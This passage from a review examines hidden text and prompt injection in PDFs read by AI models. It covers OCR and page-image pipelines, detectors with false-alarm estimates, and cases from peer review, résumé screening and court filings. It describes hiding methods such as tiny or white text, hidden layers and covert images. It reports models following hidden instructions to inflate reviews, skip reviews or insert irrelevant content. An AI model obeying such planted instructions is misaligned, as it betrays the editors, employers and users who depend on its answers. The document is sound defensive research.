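In the same study, Qwen obeyed 71 per cent of the marker and format commands when it received them as original text, 1 per cent when it received page images, and 42 per cent when it received an OCR transcript of those images. A service that runs OCR and passes the words to a model therefore keeps hidden content out just as well as one that passes the image, but it loses much of the resistance to visible commands.

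Blurring the page is a poor way to make a model more resistant to commands in it. Liu and colleagues found that smaller type and lower resolution each made Qwen much less likely to replace its answer on command, but the coarsest images also made its ordinary answers worse. Attackers also succeed more often when they can try several commands. For one type of command, the gap in success rate between text and images on Qwen fell from 37 points to 3 after eight attempts, while GPT-5-nano remained much more resistant to commands in images than in text throughout.

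### Faint text, small text and pictures

Some text in the page image is too small or faint for a person to notice. According to *Hawkeye* (2026), which describes a model trained to read tiny and noisy text, models start to struggle with clean digital text when it is about 5 pixels high. An 8-point footnote is 16 pixels high at 144 dots per inch, the resolution that worked best in *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (Ak, Mohta and colleagues, 2026). Models can therefore probably read type well below footnote size, which few people would notice at normal zoom. Faint text raises the same problem because the model receives each pixel's colour as numbers, so a tint too pale for a person to notice is still in the data. *Hawkeye* does not compare models with human readers, so it can't show how much text models can read that people would miss.

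An image does not need recognisable letters to give a model instructions. *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026) showed that an image can carry instructions that people hardly notice.

People can also read things that models can't. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (2025) reports that models with near-perfect accuracy on clean text did much worse when the characters were cut or overlaid in ways that people could still read easily. In *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026), people were 96.3 per cent accurate at reading a layer of text formed by shading, while none of six models got above 1 per cent. The same paper's lower-resolution tests show that resizing an image can change what a model reads. These designs are artificial, but they suggest that someone could print a warning that customers see and their assistants miss. The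 assistant's answer would then be incomplete even though the page was rendered faithfully.

*Image-based Prompt Injection* (2026) describes how attackers can place instructions in an image instead of in text. A classifier that receives only extracted text can't flag words in a photograph or logo. On a route that uses only page images, it can't flag any of the document's words unless the service first applies OCR to the images.

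### When two viewers draw different pages

The case for page images assumes that the service renders the page as the user sees it. But PDF programs don't always draw the same page, and the user might open the file in Acrobat while the service uses PDFium. Liu and Ming found 154 groups of test files on which engines disagreed. The extracted text differed in 72 of them, and only the picture differed in the other 82. Liu and Ming set those 82 aside because they were studying the text that reaches models, but these are the groups that matter for a service that reads page images. It is unknown whether any of them could mislead a model. The count also doesn't show how often ordinary files look different, because the researchers altered the test files to provoke disagreement.

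Layers are one likely cause of differences between renderers. A technical drawing might have English and French labels on separate layers, and two programs may show different ones. Annotations are another. A PDF stores comments and form fields separately from the page's content stream, so a program may draw the page with or without them. One program may also repair a malformed font while another substitutes a different typeface or leaves a gap. Even in the finished benchmark, some harmless details varied between renderers.

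In principle, a sender could create an invoice that shows one total in a common PDF viewer and another in the service's renderer. The assistant would then accurately report the total on the page image it received. The service can make the difference visible by showing its page images next to the answer instead of leaving the user to open the file in another program.

### What models lose without extracted text

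Several recent studies asked models the same questions while changing only the form of the document. *Text, Pixels, or Both?* (Pottanigari, Kharaghani and colleagues, 2026) used a software company's support articles and MMLongBench-Doc, a public collection of long documents with many charts and tables. Ak and colleagues also used MMLongBench-Doc. *Found but Not Read* (Xia, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave small open models 16 pages and asked for a fact on one of them. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, and the methods differ too much to compare one row with another.

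| Test | Text only | Page images only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pottanigari and colleagues, support articles, average of four models | 63.0 | 69.8 | 72.3 |
| Pottanigari and colleagues, public collection, average of four models | 57.1 | 65.6 | 64.2 |
| Ak and colleagues, public collection, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.0 | 47.7 | 52.2 |
| Ak and colleagues, public collection, Qwen3.5-9B | 39.0 | 55.9 | Not tested |
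| Xia and colleagues, one fact, Qwen3-VL-2B | Not tested | 35.0 | 50.6 with OCR text, 69.1 with the PDF's own text |

If a service has to choose one form, images usually work better than text for documents like these. Support articles especially favour images, because 94 per cent of the questions needed visual evidence, and Pottanigari and colleagues extracted the text with OCR, which adds errors. But when the model received whole documents, images cost 1.9 times as much as text and took about twice as long.

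Adding text to the images helps some models and harms others. It raised both GPT models' scores by about 5 points on the support articles when they received only the relevant pages, but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 69.0 to 62.3 per cent on the public collection. For 19 to 25 per cent of questions, only text or only images led to the right answer, so dropping either one loses some correct answers.

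The type of evidence explains part of this. On the public collection, Xia and colleagues found that adding text raised scores by 8.5 points when the answer was in prose and lowered them by 4.6 when it was in a chart or figure. Tables are less clear-cut. Ak and colleagues found that an extractor that preserves table structure matched or beat page images on table questions.

Long documents are harder to process as images. Claude's API accepted at most 100 images per request, so for longer files Ak and colleagues had to fit several pages into each image at lower resolution. On a second collection with longer documents, Sonnet 4.5 scored 36.0 per cent from images and 59.5 per cent from plain extracted text. Sending only the five most relevant pages as images raised its score to 64.4 per cent. The software that chose those pages also worked from page images, so hidden content could not influence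 the selection.

Models perform only slightly worse when they read plain prose as images. Liu and colleagues rendered text documents as images and found that all six models kept at least 93 per cent of their text score on ordinary questions. On questions that required two separate passages, however, Qwen3-VL-8B kept only 62 per cent and GPT-5-nano 89 per cent.

Even capable models have trouble reading exact strings from images. When Zhang and colleagues rendered everything that coding agents read as images, the share of programming tasks solved fell from 66 to 56 per cent for GPT-5.4 mini and from 66 to 57 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, though Kimi-K2.6 did no worse. One misread character can ruin a code edit or a bank account number. Conventional OCR makes such mistakes too. Pottanigari and colleagues compared five systems on receipts. The best recovered 88 per cent of the words, and the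 widely used Tesseract recovered 47 per cent, although rendered digital pages should be easier to read than receipts.

Sharper images may not help much. Google says that quality for standard documents typically stops improving beyond Gemini's medium resolution setting. Xia and colleagues found that small models could read the relevant passage but often failed to find it among 16 dense pages. Adding cropped images of the relevant passages to the input produced about 90 per cent of the gain that OCR text did, but drawing red boxes around those passages on the full pages produced no gain.

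Crops look like a good compromise for security because they contain no hidden content and don't turn visible commands back into text, but they don't recover everything the PDF's own text provides. That text improved results about twice as much as OCR text did, and it still added 23 points for a model four times the size.

### Whether a person can check the page

Defenders of page images reasonably argue that, despite the remaining risks, whatever misleads the model is at least on the page, where a person can find it. If a sender prints a false total in tiny type, anyone who zooms in can see it, and the recipient can point to it in a dispute. If the content is hidden, the recipient may need special software to find the source of the wrong answer.

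The argument that a person can check the rendered page is weaker when nobody looks at it, as in automated CV screening, or when checking is tedious, as with a 120-page contract. It fails for the covert images that Ding and colleagues studied, because a person can look at the page without noticing anything wrong. It also assumes that the person is checking the same image the model received.

A service can make checking much easier by showing, next to each important claim, the page number and a crop from the image it gave the model. The user can then check a few lines instead of the whole contract, and enlarge them if the print is small. But the crops won't help the user find an exception the model missed on page 110, because they only show where the model's claims came from.

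## Whether checks on the file catch hidden content

Most services give the model extracted text, with or without page images. To keep hidden content out, a service therefore has to check that text or the file itself. It can inspect only the extracted words, examine the file's structure, or compare the text with the rendered page, which is the slowest method.

### Classifiers that read the extracted text

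A text classifier is the easiest check to add, because it needs only the string the service already sends to the model. Meta offers a free family of such classifiers called Prompt Guard. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* describes the second version, which comes in two sizes (86 million and 22 million parameters) and labels text as benign or malicious.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian gave Prompt Guard the extracted text of 2,919 test PDFs, of which 973 contained a hidden instruction. Its recall, the share of those 973 that it flagged, was 0.252. So it caught about 245 and missed about 728. The researchers also report an F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of alarms that are correct:

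$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Prompt Guard's F1 was 0.390, which implies a precision of about 0.86, or roughly 40 false alarms among the 1,946 harmless files. It missed most of the harmful files.

Flattening is one likely reason, because it removes the signs that text was hidden and leaves the classifier with only the wording. That wording may look harmless, since a request to stress a report's strengths could come from an ordinary cover letter.

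Prompt Guard's narrow definition of an attack may matter just as much. According to Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*, the second version calls text malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Some hidden messages in the test files tried to steer a summary or misuse a tool, which a message can do without mentioning earlier instructions. The first version also had a label for instructions embedded in other people's content, which Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M* recommended using for such material. Meta dropped the label from the second version because it proved too broad to be useful. Thienpreecha and Subramanian cite both versions without saying which they ran, so it is hard to tell how much of the low recall comes from flattening.

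Both versions also have a context window of only 512 tokens. The text of the 120-page contract from earlier might use 40,000 to 180,000 tokens by Anthropic's estimates. If the software cuts the text off at 512 tokens, the classifier receives at most the first page and a half. Even a single dense page can exceed the window. Thienpreecha and Subramanian tested one-page files and don't say whether they split the text, so truncation may have lowered the recall too.

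Meta recommends splitting long text into segments and scanning them all in parallel. This covers the whole file, but every segment is another chance of a false alarm. If the classifier wrongly flags a harmless segment with probability $f$, and the segments are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ segments is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

The contract needs between 79 and 352 segments. With an invented but fairly optimistic $f$ of 0.1 per cent, a harmless contract would trigger an alarm between 8 and 30 per cent of the time. A boundary between segments can also cut an instruction in half. Overlapping the segments helps but increases their number.

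### Detectors that also use the file's structure

If flattening destroys the evidence of hidden content, a detector that reads the file before flattening should do better. Thienpreecha and Subramanian built the CrackedPDFs benchmark, published in July 2026, to test this. It has 29,322 PDFs generated from 4,983 base documents, and exactly a third of the PDFs contain a hidden instruction. All the PDFs are synthetic single pages made from fourteen templates, such as invoices, memos, worksheets and course handouts.

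The benchmark also includes matched controls, which are harmless variants of the same base documents. Without them, a detector could score well by recognising traces of the program that made the injected files. The researchers put all versions of each document in the same set, either training or test, so no detector could be tested on a variant of a document it had memorised in training.

| Detector | F1 on the 2,919 test files |
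|---|---|
| Hybrid of structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| Structure only, XGBoost (many decision trees combined) | 0.651 |
| Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| Structure only, logistic regression | 0.502 |
| Prompt Guard, text only | 0.390 |
| Word frequencies (TF-IDF), text only | Perfect, but relied on shortcuts |

A detector that flagged every file would have a recall of 1 and a precision of one third, which gives an F1 of 0.5. The logistic regression was therefore about as useful as no detector. F1 alone is a poor guide to which detector to install, because Prompt Guard's score is even lower, yet a service would surely prefer its few, mostly correct alarms to an alarm on every file.

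The perfect score in the last row is misleading because the model had partly learned to recognise the benchmark. The generator had wrapped each hidden message in a fixed marker so that the researchers could verify their files. TF-IDF gives a word more weight the more often it appears in one document and the rarer it is in the others, and the researchers' audit found such markers and other synthetic wording among the terms with the most weight. The hybrid detector worked from text without the markers, and the same audit found none of them in its input.

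The researchers also retrained the hybrid on randomly shuffled labels, and its F1 fell to 0.500, so the procedure itself is unlikely to produce high scores. The test does not rule out shortcuts, though, because shuffling the labels also breaks the link between a telltale marker and the right answer. The text-only model's F1 would presumably have fallen too.

The hybrid missed only 2 of the 973 injected files and raised 78 false alarms, at least 77 of them on matched controls. This follows from its 95.9 per cent accuracy on a smaller test set of the 973 injected files and 973 matched controls, which means 79 or 80 errors, including the two missed injections. The hybrid wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of the controls and almost none of the other harmless files. Real PDFs come from many programs and contain scans, stamps and repairs, so they may well cause more false alarms than the clean synthetic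 files did.

Thienpreecha and Subramanian also report that the hybrid scored the injected file higher than its matched control in all 973 pairs. This is good evidence that the hybrid responds to the injection, but a service receives each file without a matched control, so it has to choose a single threshold for all files.

The weak results for structure alone cast doubt on the idea that structure holds the missing evidence, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian conclude that the evidence is not purely structural. They don't report results for a text-only model trained on the same cleaned text, which would have shown how much structure adds to the hybrid. The same hidden messages may also have appeared in both the training and test files, since the researchers describe grouping the files by base document and not by message.

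The hybrid had mixed results on attack families that were not in its training data. It did well on several, but on messages hidden as acrostics, where the initial letters spell out the text, it ranked the injected file above its control in only 42.4 per cent of pairs, which is worse than chance. On another family, which the researchers call microglyph steganography, it ranked every pair correctly but had a low F1 against the full set of harmless files, because its scores no longer fitted the threshold.

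CrackedPDFs includes no attacks adapted to the detector. An attacker who can test files against a detector will look for a family it handles badly, so the results on unseen families are a better guide to its security than the 0.960.

### Filters built into converters

Unlike a detector, which flags a whole file, a filter removes only the suspicious text. Liu and Ming tested the filters that OpenDataLoader switches on by default. These suppressed three of the eleven hidden-content mechanisms: tiny text, text squashed to zero height, and text on hidden layers. The other eight still came through, including some that seem to belong to categories the project lists as filtered. The converter also failed on one kind of overridden text and two changes of reading order, bringing its total failures to 11.

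OpenDataLoader did better than PyPDF and PDFMiner, which returned the hidden text for all eleven mechanisms. But LlamaParse, which does not advertise filters for hidden text, failed on only 10 of the 25 mechanisms. A developer choosing a converter for safety would learn more from testing it than from reading its feature list. Later versions of OpenDataLoader may behave differently.

Liu and Ming found that the file route of Kimi K2.6 largely suppressed hidden paragraphs that stood alone in the one-page news articles. Most of the same mechanisms still worked in the question-answering task, where the hidden text was a short addition to something visible. The researchers infer that the filter works on whole chunks of text. Testing only summaries would therefore have overstated Kimi's protection against hidden content. Short additions are the greater danger for many business documents, since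 a few extra characters can change an account number.

Every visibility filter also needs a cut-off, and some properties, such as type size, have no natural one. OneOffTech's *Ultraviolet* points out that a sentence goes gradually from invisible to tiny to readable as its type gets larger. A low minimum size lets through text that hardly anyone would notice, while a high one removes the small print of a contract, which people can read and which may be what the user is asking about. The filter then creates a view mismatch itself, because the model no longer receives text that is on the page.

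The software can also label doubtful text instead of deleting it. A code change in the converter Unstructured, shown on SemanticDiff, takes roughly this approach. The developers' test file is a scanned page with one line of real text at the bottom and invisible OCR text for everything else. The changed code no longer labels a passage as extracted from the page if it contains more than a trivial amount of invisible text. A search index could keep such passages while an assistant that approves payments ignored them. However, the label would be the same for a planted sentence and a legitimate OCR transcript, because it only records that the text is invisible.

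### Scanning for risky structures

Liu and Ming's scanner searches a PDF's objects, drawing commands, layers and fonts for structures that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page. It only selects files for a closer comparison. Because it does not search for particular words, it can in principle flag a file whose hidden content is a plain false statement.

The scanner's rules triggered on all 25 of the benchmark's mechanisms, but this is a weak test because the researchers had written each rule for the file it was meant to catch. They also tried the scanner on seven samples from an open-source toolkit for PDF prompt injection, and it flagged five. The two it missed used metadata and invisible Unicode characters, which are outside the 25 mechanisms. The toolkit's own scanner flagged only six of the 25, which suggests that each tool mostly detects the methods its developers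 had thought of.

Liu and Ming measured false alarms by running the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers from security and AI conferences. An alarm counts as high-confidence if the flagged structure directly changes the extracted text or closely matches a confirmed mechanism. The table gives the percentage of files with an alarm.

| Family | Academic, any alarm | Academic, high-confidence | Web, any alarm | Web, high-confidence |
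|---|---|---|---|---|
| Font decoding | 6.81 | 6.81 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Changed reading order | 3.08 | 0.00 | 1.53 | 0.00 |
| Hidden content | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Overridden text | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Alarm rates depend heavily on the kind of document. Font-decoding alarms are rare on the web but affect one academic paper in fifteen, mostly because TeX software leaves out the character tables. Columns and tables set off the reading-order rule, so the scanner never treats that rule's alarms as high-confidence.

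The researchers treat both collections as harmless, and their inspection of 30 font-decoding alarms supports this. The assumption is less certain for the few hidden-content alarms. Their rate of 0.11 per cent corresponds to about five academic papers, from a collection that includes a random sample from ICML, a machine-learning conference. According to Murray, the organisers of ICML 2025 found hidden prompts in papers they had accepted, so some of the five alarms could be correct.

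Even a modest false-alarm rate becomes a problem when hostile files are rare. At 6.81 per cent, 10,000 academic PDFs produce about 681 font-decoding alarms. Suppose ten of the files are hostile and the scanner catches all ten. If $\pi$ is the share of hostile files, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-alarm rate, the probability that a flagged file is hostile is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.001}{0.001 + 0.999 \times 0.0681} \approx 1.4\%.$$

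A reviewer would have to open about 69 flagged papers for each hostile one, and would probably stop looking carefully long before finding the tenth hostile one. The next table repeats the calculation with other measured rates. Each calculation is for 10,000 files, of which ten are hostile and all ten are caught.

| Check | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Share of alarms that are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
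| Scanner, font decoding, academic files | 6.81% | About 680 | 1.4% |
| CrackedPDFs hybrid detector | 4.0% | About 400 | 2.4% |
| Scanner, high-confidence hidden content, web files | 0.28% | About 28 | 26% |
| Scanner, high-confidence hidden content, academic files | 0.04% | About 4 | 71% |

The hybrid detector did very well on a benchmark where a third of the files were hostile, but if only one file in a thousand were hostile, nearly all its alarms would be false. The scanner's hidden-content rule is much more practical, and a service that receives mostly academic papers could reasonably have a person check every alarm the rule raises.

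The reviewers who accepted Liu and Ming's study noted that the scanner may be unsuitable for some applications, because its rigid rules don't let users accept a few more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, and because a structure it flags may pose no risk to a language model.

The scanner's main advantage is speed. It took under 0.3 seconds a file on the academic papers, while rendering and OCR took over 20 seconds on the same computer. For 10,000 papers, scanning would take at most 50 minutes, and rendering and OCR more than 55 hours. A service could scan everything and run OCR only on flagged files. With 681 font-decoding alarms, the two steps together would take between four and five hours. However, the comparison would also miss any mechanism that the scanner misses.

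### Comparing the page with the text

PhantomLint, Murray's tool, also saves time by running OCR only on selected passages, but it selects them by meaning instead of structure. A small language model compares the meaning of each passage with ten phrases typical of hidden prompts. If a passage is close enough to one of them, PhantomLint checks whether the passage's words are missing from the OCR result for that part of the page.

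Before extracting the text, the tool widens the page boundaries and switches on all layers, because its extraction library would otherwise skip some text. Before running OCR, it blurs low-contrast parts of the image. Without this, the OCR program could read almost-white text that a person can't see on a white page.

The method depends on the blurring because it uses OCR to establish what a person can see. If the OCR could read text that a person can't see, the check would treat that hidden text as visible.

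Murray tested the tool on PDFs and web pages:

| Files | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic files with a hidden prompt | 26 | Flagged all |
| Real files with a hidden prompt | 113 | Flagged all |
| Real files with a visible prompt | 6 | Flagged none |
| Accepted papers from ICML 2025 | 3,257 | 3 false alarms |

The synthetic files hid content in a range of ways, including false fonts, and the tool needed no special rule for most of these methods. It also did not flag the six files that contained a visible prompt, although six is a small sample. A text classifier can't be expected to avoid flagging such files.

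Seventeen of the 113 real files were preprints that another researcher had already reported. Murray found the others by searching Google for phrases common in hidden prompts, and those phrases overlap with PhantomLint's own list. The perfect result on these files therefore shows that the tool can tell whether a familiar prompt is hidden, but not how often it would recognise a prompt in unfamiliar wording. The tool can also use a ready-made prompt detector, LLM-Guard, instead of the list, but Murray found the list more accurate.

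The test on ICML papers also doesn't show whether PhantomLint missed any hidden prompts, because nobody checked the 3,254 unflagged papers by hand. Murray chose the ICML papers because the organisers had reported hidden prompts, but all three that PhantomLint flagged were false alarms. The authors may have removed the prompts before publication, or the tool may have missed some.

The false-alarm rate is low, at three in 3,257 papers, or 0.092 per cent. At that rate, 10,000 papers would give about nine false alarms. If ten of those papers were hostile and the check caught them all, just over half the alarms would be correct. OCR errors next to prompt-like wording caused all three false alarms. Two involved letters outside the English alphabet, and the third involved a long passage that the authors had deliberately set in very small type.

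Part of this precision comes from ignoring any mismatch that doesn't resemble a prompt. A check that also looked for false prices and dates could raise far more false alarms. None of these studies measured a false-alarm rate on a large collection of ordinary PDFs.

PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, while Liu and Ming needed about 20 seconds to render and OCR a whole paper on a faster desktop. A conference could easily run PhantomLint on a few thousand submissions, but a chat service whose users expect an answer within seconds would need at least a much faster implementation.

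### Differences that a service should accept

Comparing the page image with the file's text works better for searchable scans than a visibility filter, because the comparison can match the invisible OCR words to words in the image and accept them.

In practice the match is seldom exact. Unstructured's developers, in the change that SemanticDiff displays, describe such text as often poor and only roughly matching the page. Suppose the stored OCR text and the service's new OCR each get 98 per cent of words right, and their errors are independent. On a page of 400 words, they would disagree on about

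$$400 \times (1 - 0.98^2) \approx 16 \text{ words}.$$

A 20-page scan would have over 300 disagreements between the stored text and the service's own OCR result, and any one of them could be a deliberately altered amount. The service can use its own result without settling each disagreement, because the stored text is only an older attempt to read the same image. The new result may contain errors too, but the sender can't choose them by editing the stored text.

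Alternative text is harder to distinguish from planted text. The creator of an accessible PDF may attach a description to a chart, such as "sales rose from 2 million to 3 million", for screen readers to read aloud. If the extractor returns the description, the comparison will find words that appear nowhere on the page, as it would with a planted sentence. OCR can't show whether the description is true. A multimodal model could compare it with the chart, but the check would depend on how well the model reads charts.

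How the service should handle the description depends on its processing route. If the model also receives the page image, the service can drop the description with little loss. On a text-only route, the description may be the only trace of the chart, so a service might keep it but label it as the sender's. Watermarks can also consist of transparent text, as OneOffTech notes, but they are simpler to handle because an assistant can usually answer just as well without them.

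Some hidden text has a purpose that many people would defend. Murray found a preprint with a hidden instruction for any AI reviewer to include a particular phrase in its review, so that the authors could detect misconduct by reviewers who handed the work to a chatbot. A service can't verify that motive, and the instruction would change the review without the knowledge of the person who requested it. Liu and Ming's test of materiality depends only on whether the difference changes the answer, regardless of motive. By that test, a service would have to withhold the instruction from the model or tell the user about it.

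## What models do with hidden content that reaches them

Every check on the file misses something, so some hidden content will reach the model. The model may then repeat a false statement as fact, follow a hidden instruction, or flag the oddity to the user. Developers' training against hidden content mainly aims to stop models from following hidden instructions, and it does much less to stop them from repeating false statements.

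### All three outcomes in one quiz

Claude and Codex remarked that a sixth problem in Howard's algebra quiz wasn't on the page, but solved it anyway. The quiz also contained other hidden additions: a question about the AI solver's provider and version, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and an instruction based on *The Shining*. Two of the visible questions were in reverse order in the extracted text.

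The user's prompt asked only for a complete worked answer sheet. Neither assistant complied with the signature request, reproduced the phrase from the film, or visibly answered the question about its identity. Both kept the visible questions in their printed order. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI as document content, not instructions.

The sixth problem probably got through because it required nothing outside the task. The user wanted answers to the quiz, so the hidden problem, though phrased as an instruction, was in effect a false statement about what the quiz contained. A teacher who read either answer sheet would see the remark about the discrepancy, but in an automated system, the next program might keep the answers and discard the remark.

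Howard did not control how the assistants processed the PDF. They may have compared the text with a page image or found clues in the file itself.

### Why training does little against false statements

Training against injection teaches a model not to follow instructions in a document, but it doesn't cover a false payment date, which contains no instruction. Developers can't simply extend the training to factual claims, because a model that treated every statement in a document as unreliable would be useless for reading documents.

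On a text-only route, the model may also lack the information it needs to identify the false statement. Let $T$ be the extracted text of an invoice, including a total of £4,180. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the total was hidden or false on the page are

$$\frac{P(\text{false}\mid T)}{P(\text{genuine}\mid T)}=\frac{P(T\mid \text{false})}{P(T\mid \text{genuine})}\times\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{genuine})}.$$

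If a doctored invoice and a genuine one are equally likely to produce $T$, the first fraction on the right is 1. The model then cannot tell from the text which invoice it has, and training cannot change that. Some hidden text is detectable, for example because it contradicts a visible total nearby. But if the extractor returns £4,180 *instead of* the visible £1,480, the extracted text does not contain that contradiction.

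Liu and Ming conclude that models usually treat false extracted text as ordinary evidence from the document. In every summary attack they counted as successful, the model presented the false claim as part of the article.

### Whether the page image helps

A model that also receives the page image can in principle see that the false words don't appear there. The high exposure count for Claude's chat suggests that models often fail to use this evidence. The six models in *Render Before Reading* also favoured text over images when the two conflicted, but that experiment used instructions, and the result might differ for conflicting facts.

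Models do better when told to compare a PDF's page images with its extracted text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one that wrote *Render Before Reading*, tested this on real résumés in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They gave GPT-5 each résumé's page images and extracted text, and told it to identify any text missing from the images and judge whether someone had hidden it on purpose.

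GPT-5 flagged 602 of 62,029 résumés. From manual checks, the researchers estimate that 558 of these alarms, or 92.7 per cent, were correct. A second detector, which looked for signs such as tiny type and matching colours before asking a language model about the suspicious passages, found about 166 cases that the comparison had missed. GPT-5 therefore caught roughly

$$\frac{558}{558+166}\approx 77\%$$

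of the cases that either method found. Its true recall may be lower, because both methods could have missed the same files.

This is much better than the Split-View results would suggest, although the documents and the definition of success were different. A service could add a similar instruction to every request, but the comparison also produces false alarms. Of the 85 résumés that only GPT-5's comparison flagged, 41 contained deliberately hidden text. Many of the others were flagged because the model misclassified visible text as hidden.

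The comparison also took 25 seconds and cost 1.3 cents per résumé on average. It often timed out on unusually long files, such as those over 20 pages, because the researchers sent the whole document in one request. They suggest comparing one page or section at a time, which would be necessary for a 120-page contract.

### Hidden instructions in peer review

Researchers have studied hidden instructions most closely in academic peer review, where some reviewers upload manuscripts to a chatbot instead of reading them. In July 2025, Nikkei Asia found instructions to AI reviewers in preprints from 14 institutions in eight countries, according to Search Engine Journal. *Nematomas sakinys PDF faile gali apgauti DI* (2026), a Lithuanian news article from Lrytas, reports that *Nature* independently found 18 such preprints, whose authors listed 44 institutions in 11 countries.

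In *Publish to Perish* (2025), Collu, Salviati and colleagues copied one of those instructions into two papers that had not been accepted by ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The instruction had no clear effect on GPT-4o. Across five reviews of each paper, the average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 out of 10 for one and stayed at 8.0 for the other. The reviews still listed weaknesses, although the instruction had told the model not to.

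The researchers then wrote stronger instructions. Two were requests for a favourable review, and another was meant to stop the model from reviewing the paper at all.

| Model | Papers | Average rating, clean | With first instruction | With second instruction | Review prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 7.93 | 9.79 | 9.01 | 100% |
| o3 | 2 | 6.40 | 9.39 | 8.22 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.23 | 7.78 | 8.19 | 35% |
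| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 | Not reported | Not tested | Not tested | 100% |

The GPT-4o results are the most reliable because each figure comes from 1,040 reviews (26 papers, four ways of asking for a review and ten repetitions). The Claude results come from only 40 reviews. Collu and colleagues' first attempts on Claude all failed, but after trying dozens of variants they found an approach that worked every time. A model's resistance to one hidden instruction is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle others.

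The reasoning model o3 was at least as easy to manipulate as GPT-4o. One instruction told the models to mention an irrelevant theorem. GPT-4o did so in 5 per cent of its reviews of one paper and 65 per cent of its reviews of another, while o3 did so in 99 per cent of its reviews of the same two papers. Collu and colleagues suggest that o3's reasoning may lead it to attend more closely to the whole document, including the hidden part. All four models are now old, so these figures are weak evidence of how current assistants behave.

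In the preprint *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer* (2026), Torrielli, Locci and colleagues at the University of Turin ran 5,600 trials on conference papers from before ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT followed hidden instructions in 78 per cent of cases and Gemini in 86 per cent. Instructions near the beginning of a paper had more influence than later ones.

The group's larger study appeared in the journal *Scientometrics* in July 2026. According to Search Engine Journal, the researchers ran 100 papers through ChatGPT and Gemini, testing five families of instruction at three positions in the document and repeating each test five times. That would make 15,000 trials, but the study produced 42,000 outputs, so some families presumably contained several versions. Instructions to write a positive review, to refuse the task or to direct the reviewer to an outside web address each succeeded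 more than 98 per cent of the time on both systems.

The success rate for positive reviews should be compared with the rate for clean papers. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated* (2025), which examined 1,000 AI reviews of ICLR papers, found that simple hidden instructions could raise acceptance recommendations to 100 per cent, but many models recommended acceptance more than 95 per cent of the time without them. An instruction can therefore appear to succeed nearly always while changing very little. The refusals and redirections are stronger evidence that hidden instructions work, because a chatbot asked for a review would rarely do either by chance.

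Hidden instructions can also make a review's criticism less thorough. *Invisible Text Injection* describes a May 2025 experiment in which three commercial models, prompted in three ways, reviewed four versions of a medical manuscript, each version with and without invisible text. The models were significantly worse at finding scientific flaws when the invisible text was present. Using only a model's list of problems and ignoring its recommendation would therefore not have protected an editor from the effects of the hidden text.

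ChatGPT noticed the hidden text in a test described in *Hidden AI prompt in academic papers proves effective*, an article in Cursor, the news site of Eindhoven University of Technology. It called the text "a significant integrity violation" and advised accepting the paper only if the authors removed it. However, ChatGPT had recognised the preprint as one of those publicly flagged for hidden prompts, and it became far more enthusiastic after a slight change to the instruction's wording. It had probably recognised a known case rather than detected hidden text in general.

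Collu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether some of their doctored papers contained hidden text, and it always said yes. This means little without the same question about clean papers, because GPT-4o might say yes to those too. But it suggests a model may be able to identify hidden text when asked about it, yet follow that text when asked for a review.

### Résumés and court filings

The study of 196,682 résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment company, shows that applicants who hide text mostly add lists of skills, work experience and other content meant to match the job, rather than commands. The researchers' cheaper detector flagged 2,030 of the résumés. Of the flagged files, 90.5 per cent in one collection and 95.7 per cent in the other contained no explicit instruction. Meta's Prompt Guard, which is designed to detect commands, caught only 5 of 100 confirmed cases.

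This practice is older than AI screening. In the collection that goes back to 2019, the detector flagged 0.6 to 0.8 per cent of résumés in each half-year until the end of 2023. Applicants were presumably trying to influence keyword searches. The rate rose to about 1.2 per cent in 2024 and fell to 0.67 per cent by the second half of 2025.

Zhang and colleagues call their overall figure of 1 per cent a conservative lower bound, but their data don't quite establish this. About 14 per cent of the detector's alarms were false, which lowers the true figure, while hidden text that the detector missed raises it by an unknown amount. The researchers found no hidden text in 100 résumés that both detection methods had passed, but up to about 3 per cent of such résumés could still contain it. The true total could therefore be well above or slightly below 1 per cent.

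*ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on defending AI résumé screening, cites the study for the claim that false qualifications can work more reliably than instructions. Many systems sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education and then score them, and a false skill fits into these fields more naturally than a command does. Zhang and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis about why applicants prefer false qualifications, so the claim still needs a direct test.

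*ResumeShield* also mentions controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed when its use became widespread.

In July 2026, a man representing himself in a Connecticut civil case filed documents with tiny white text that told any AI model to agree with him. Tom's Hardware's *Plaintiff busted trying to use AI prompt injection to win court case*, citing 404 Media, reports that a court worker noticed unusual spacing. According to Search Engine Journal, the judge sanctioned him in August and wrote that the attempt was improper even though it had "failed to strike a target".

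Lrytas reports a similar case in Brazil, where a labour court fined two lawyers 84,250 reais in May 2026. Their filing contained instructions in white text for an AI to treat the case superficially and not to dispute the attached documents. The court's own software detected the hidden text.

### Hidden text as a trap for AI users

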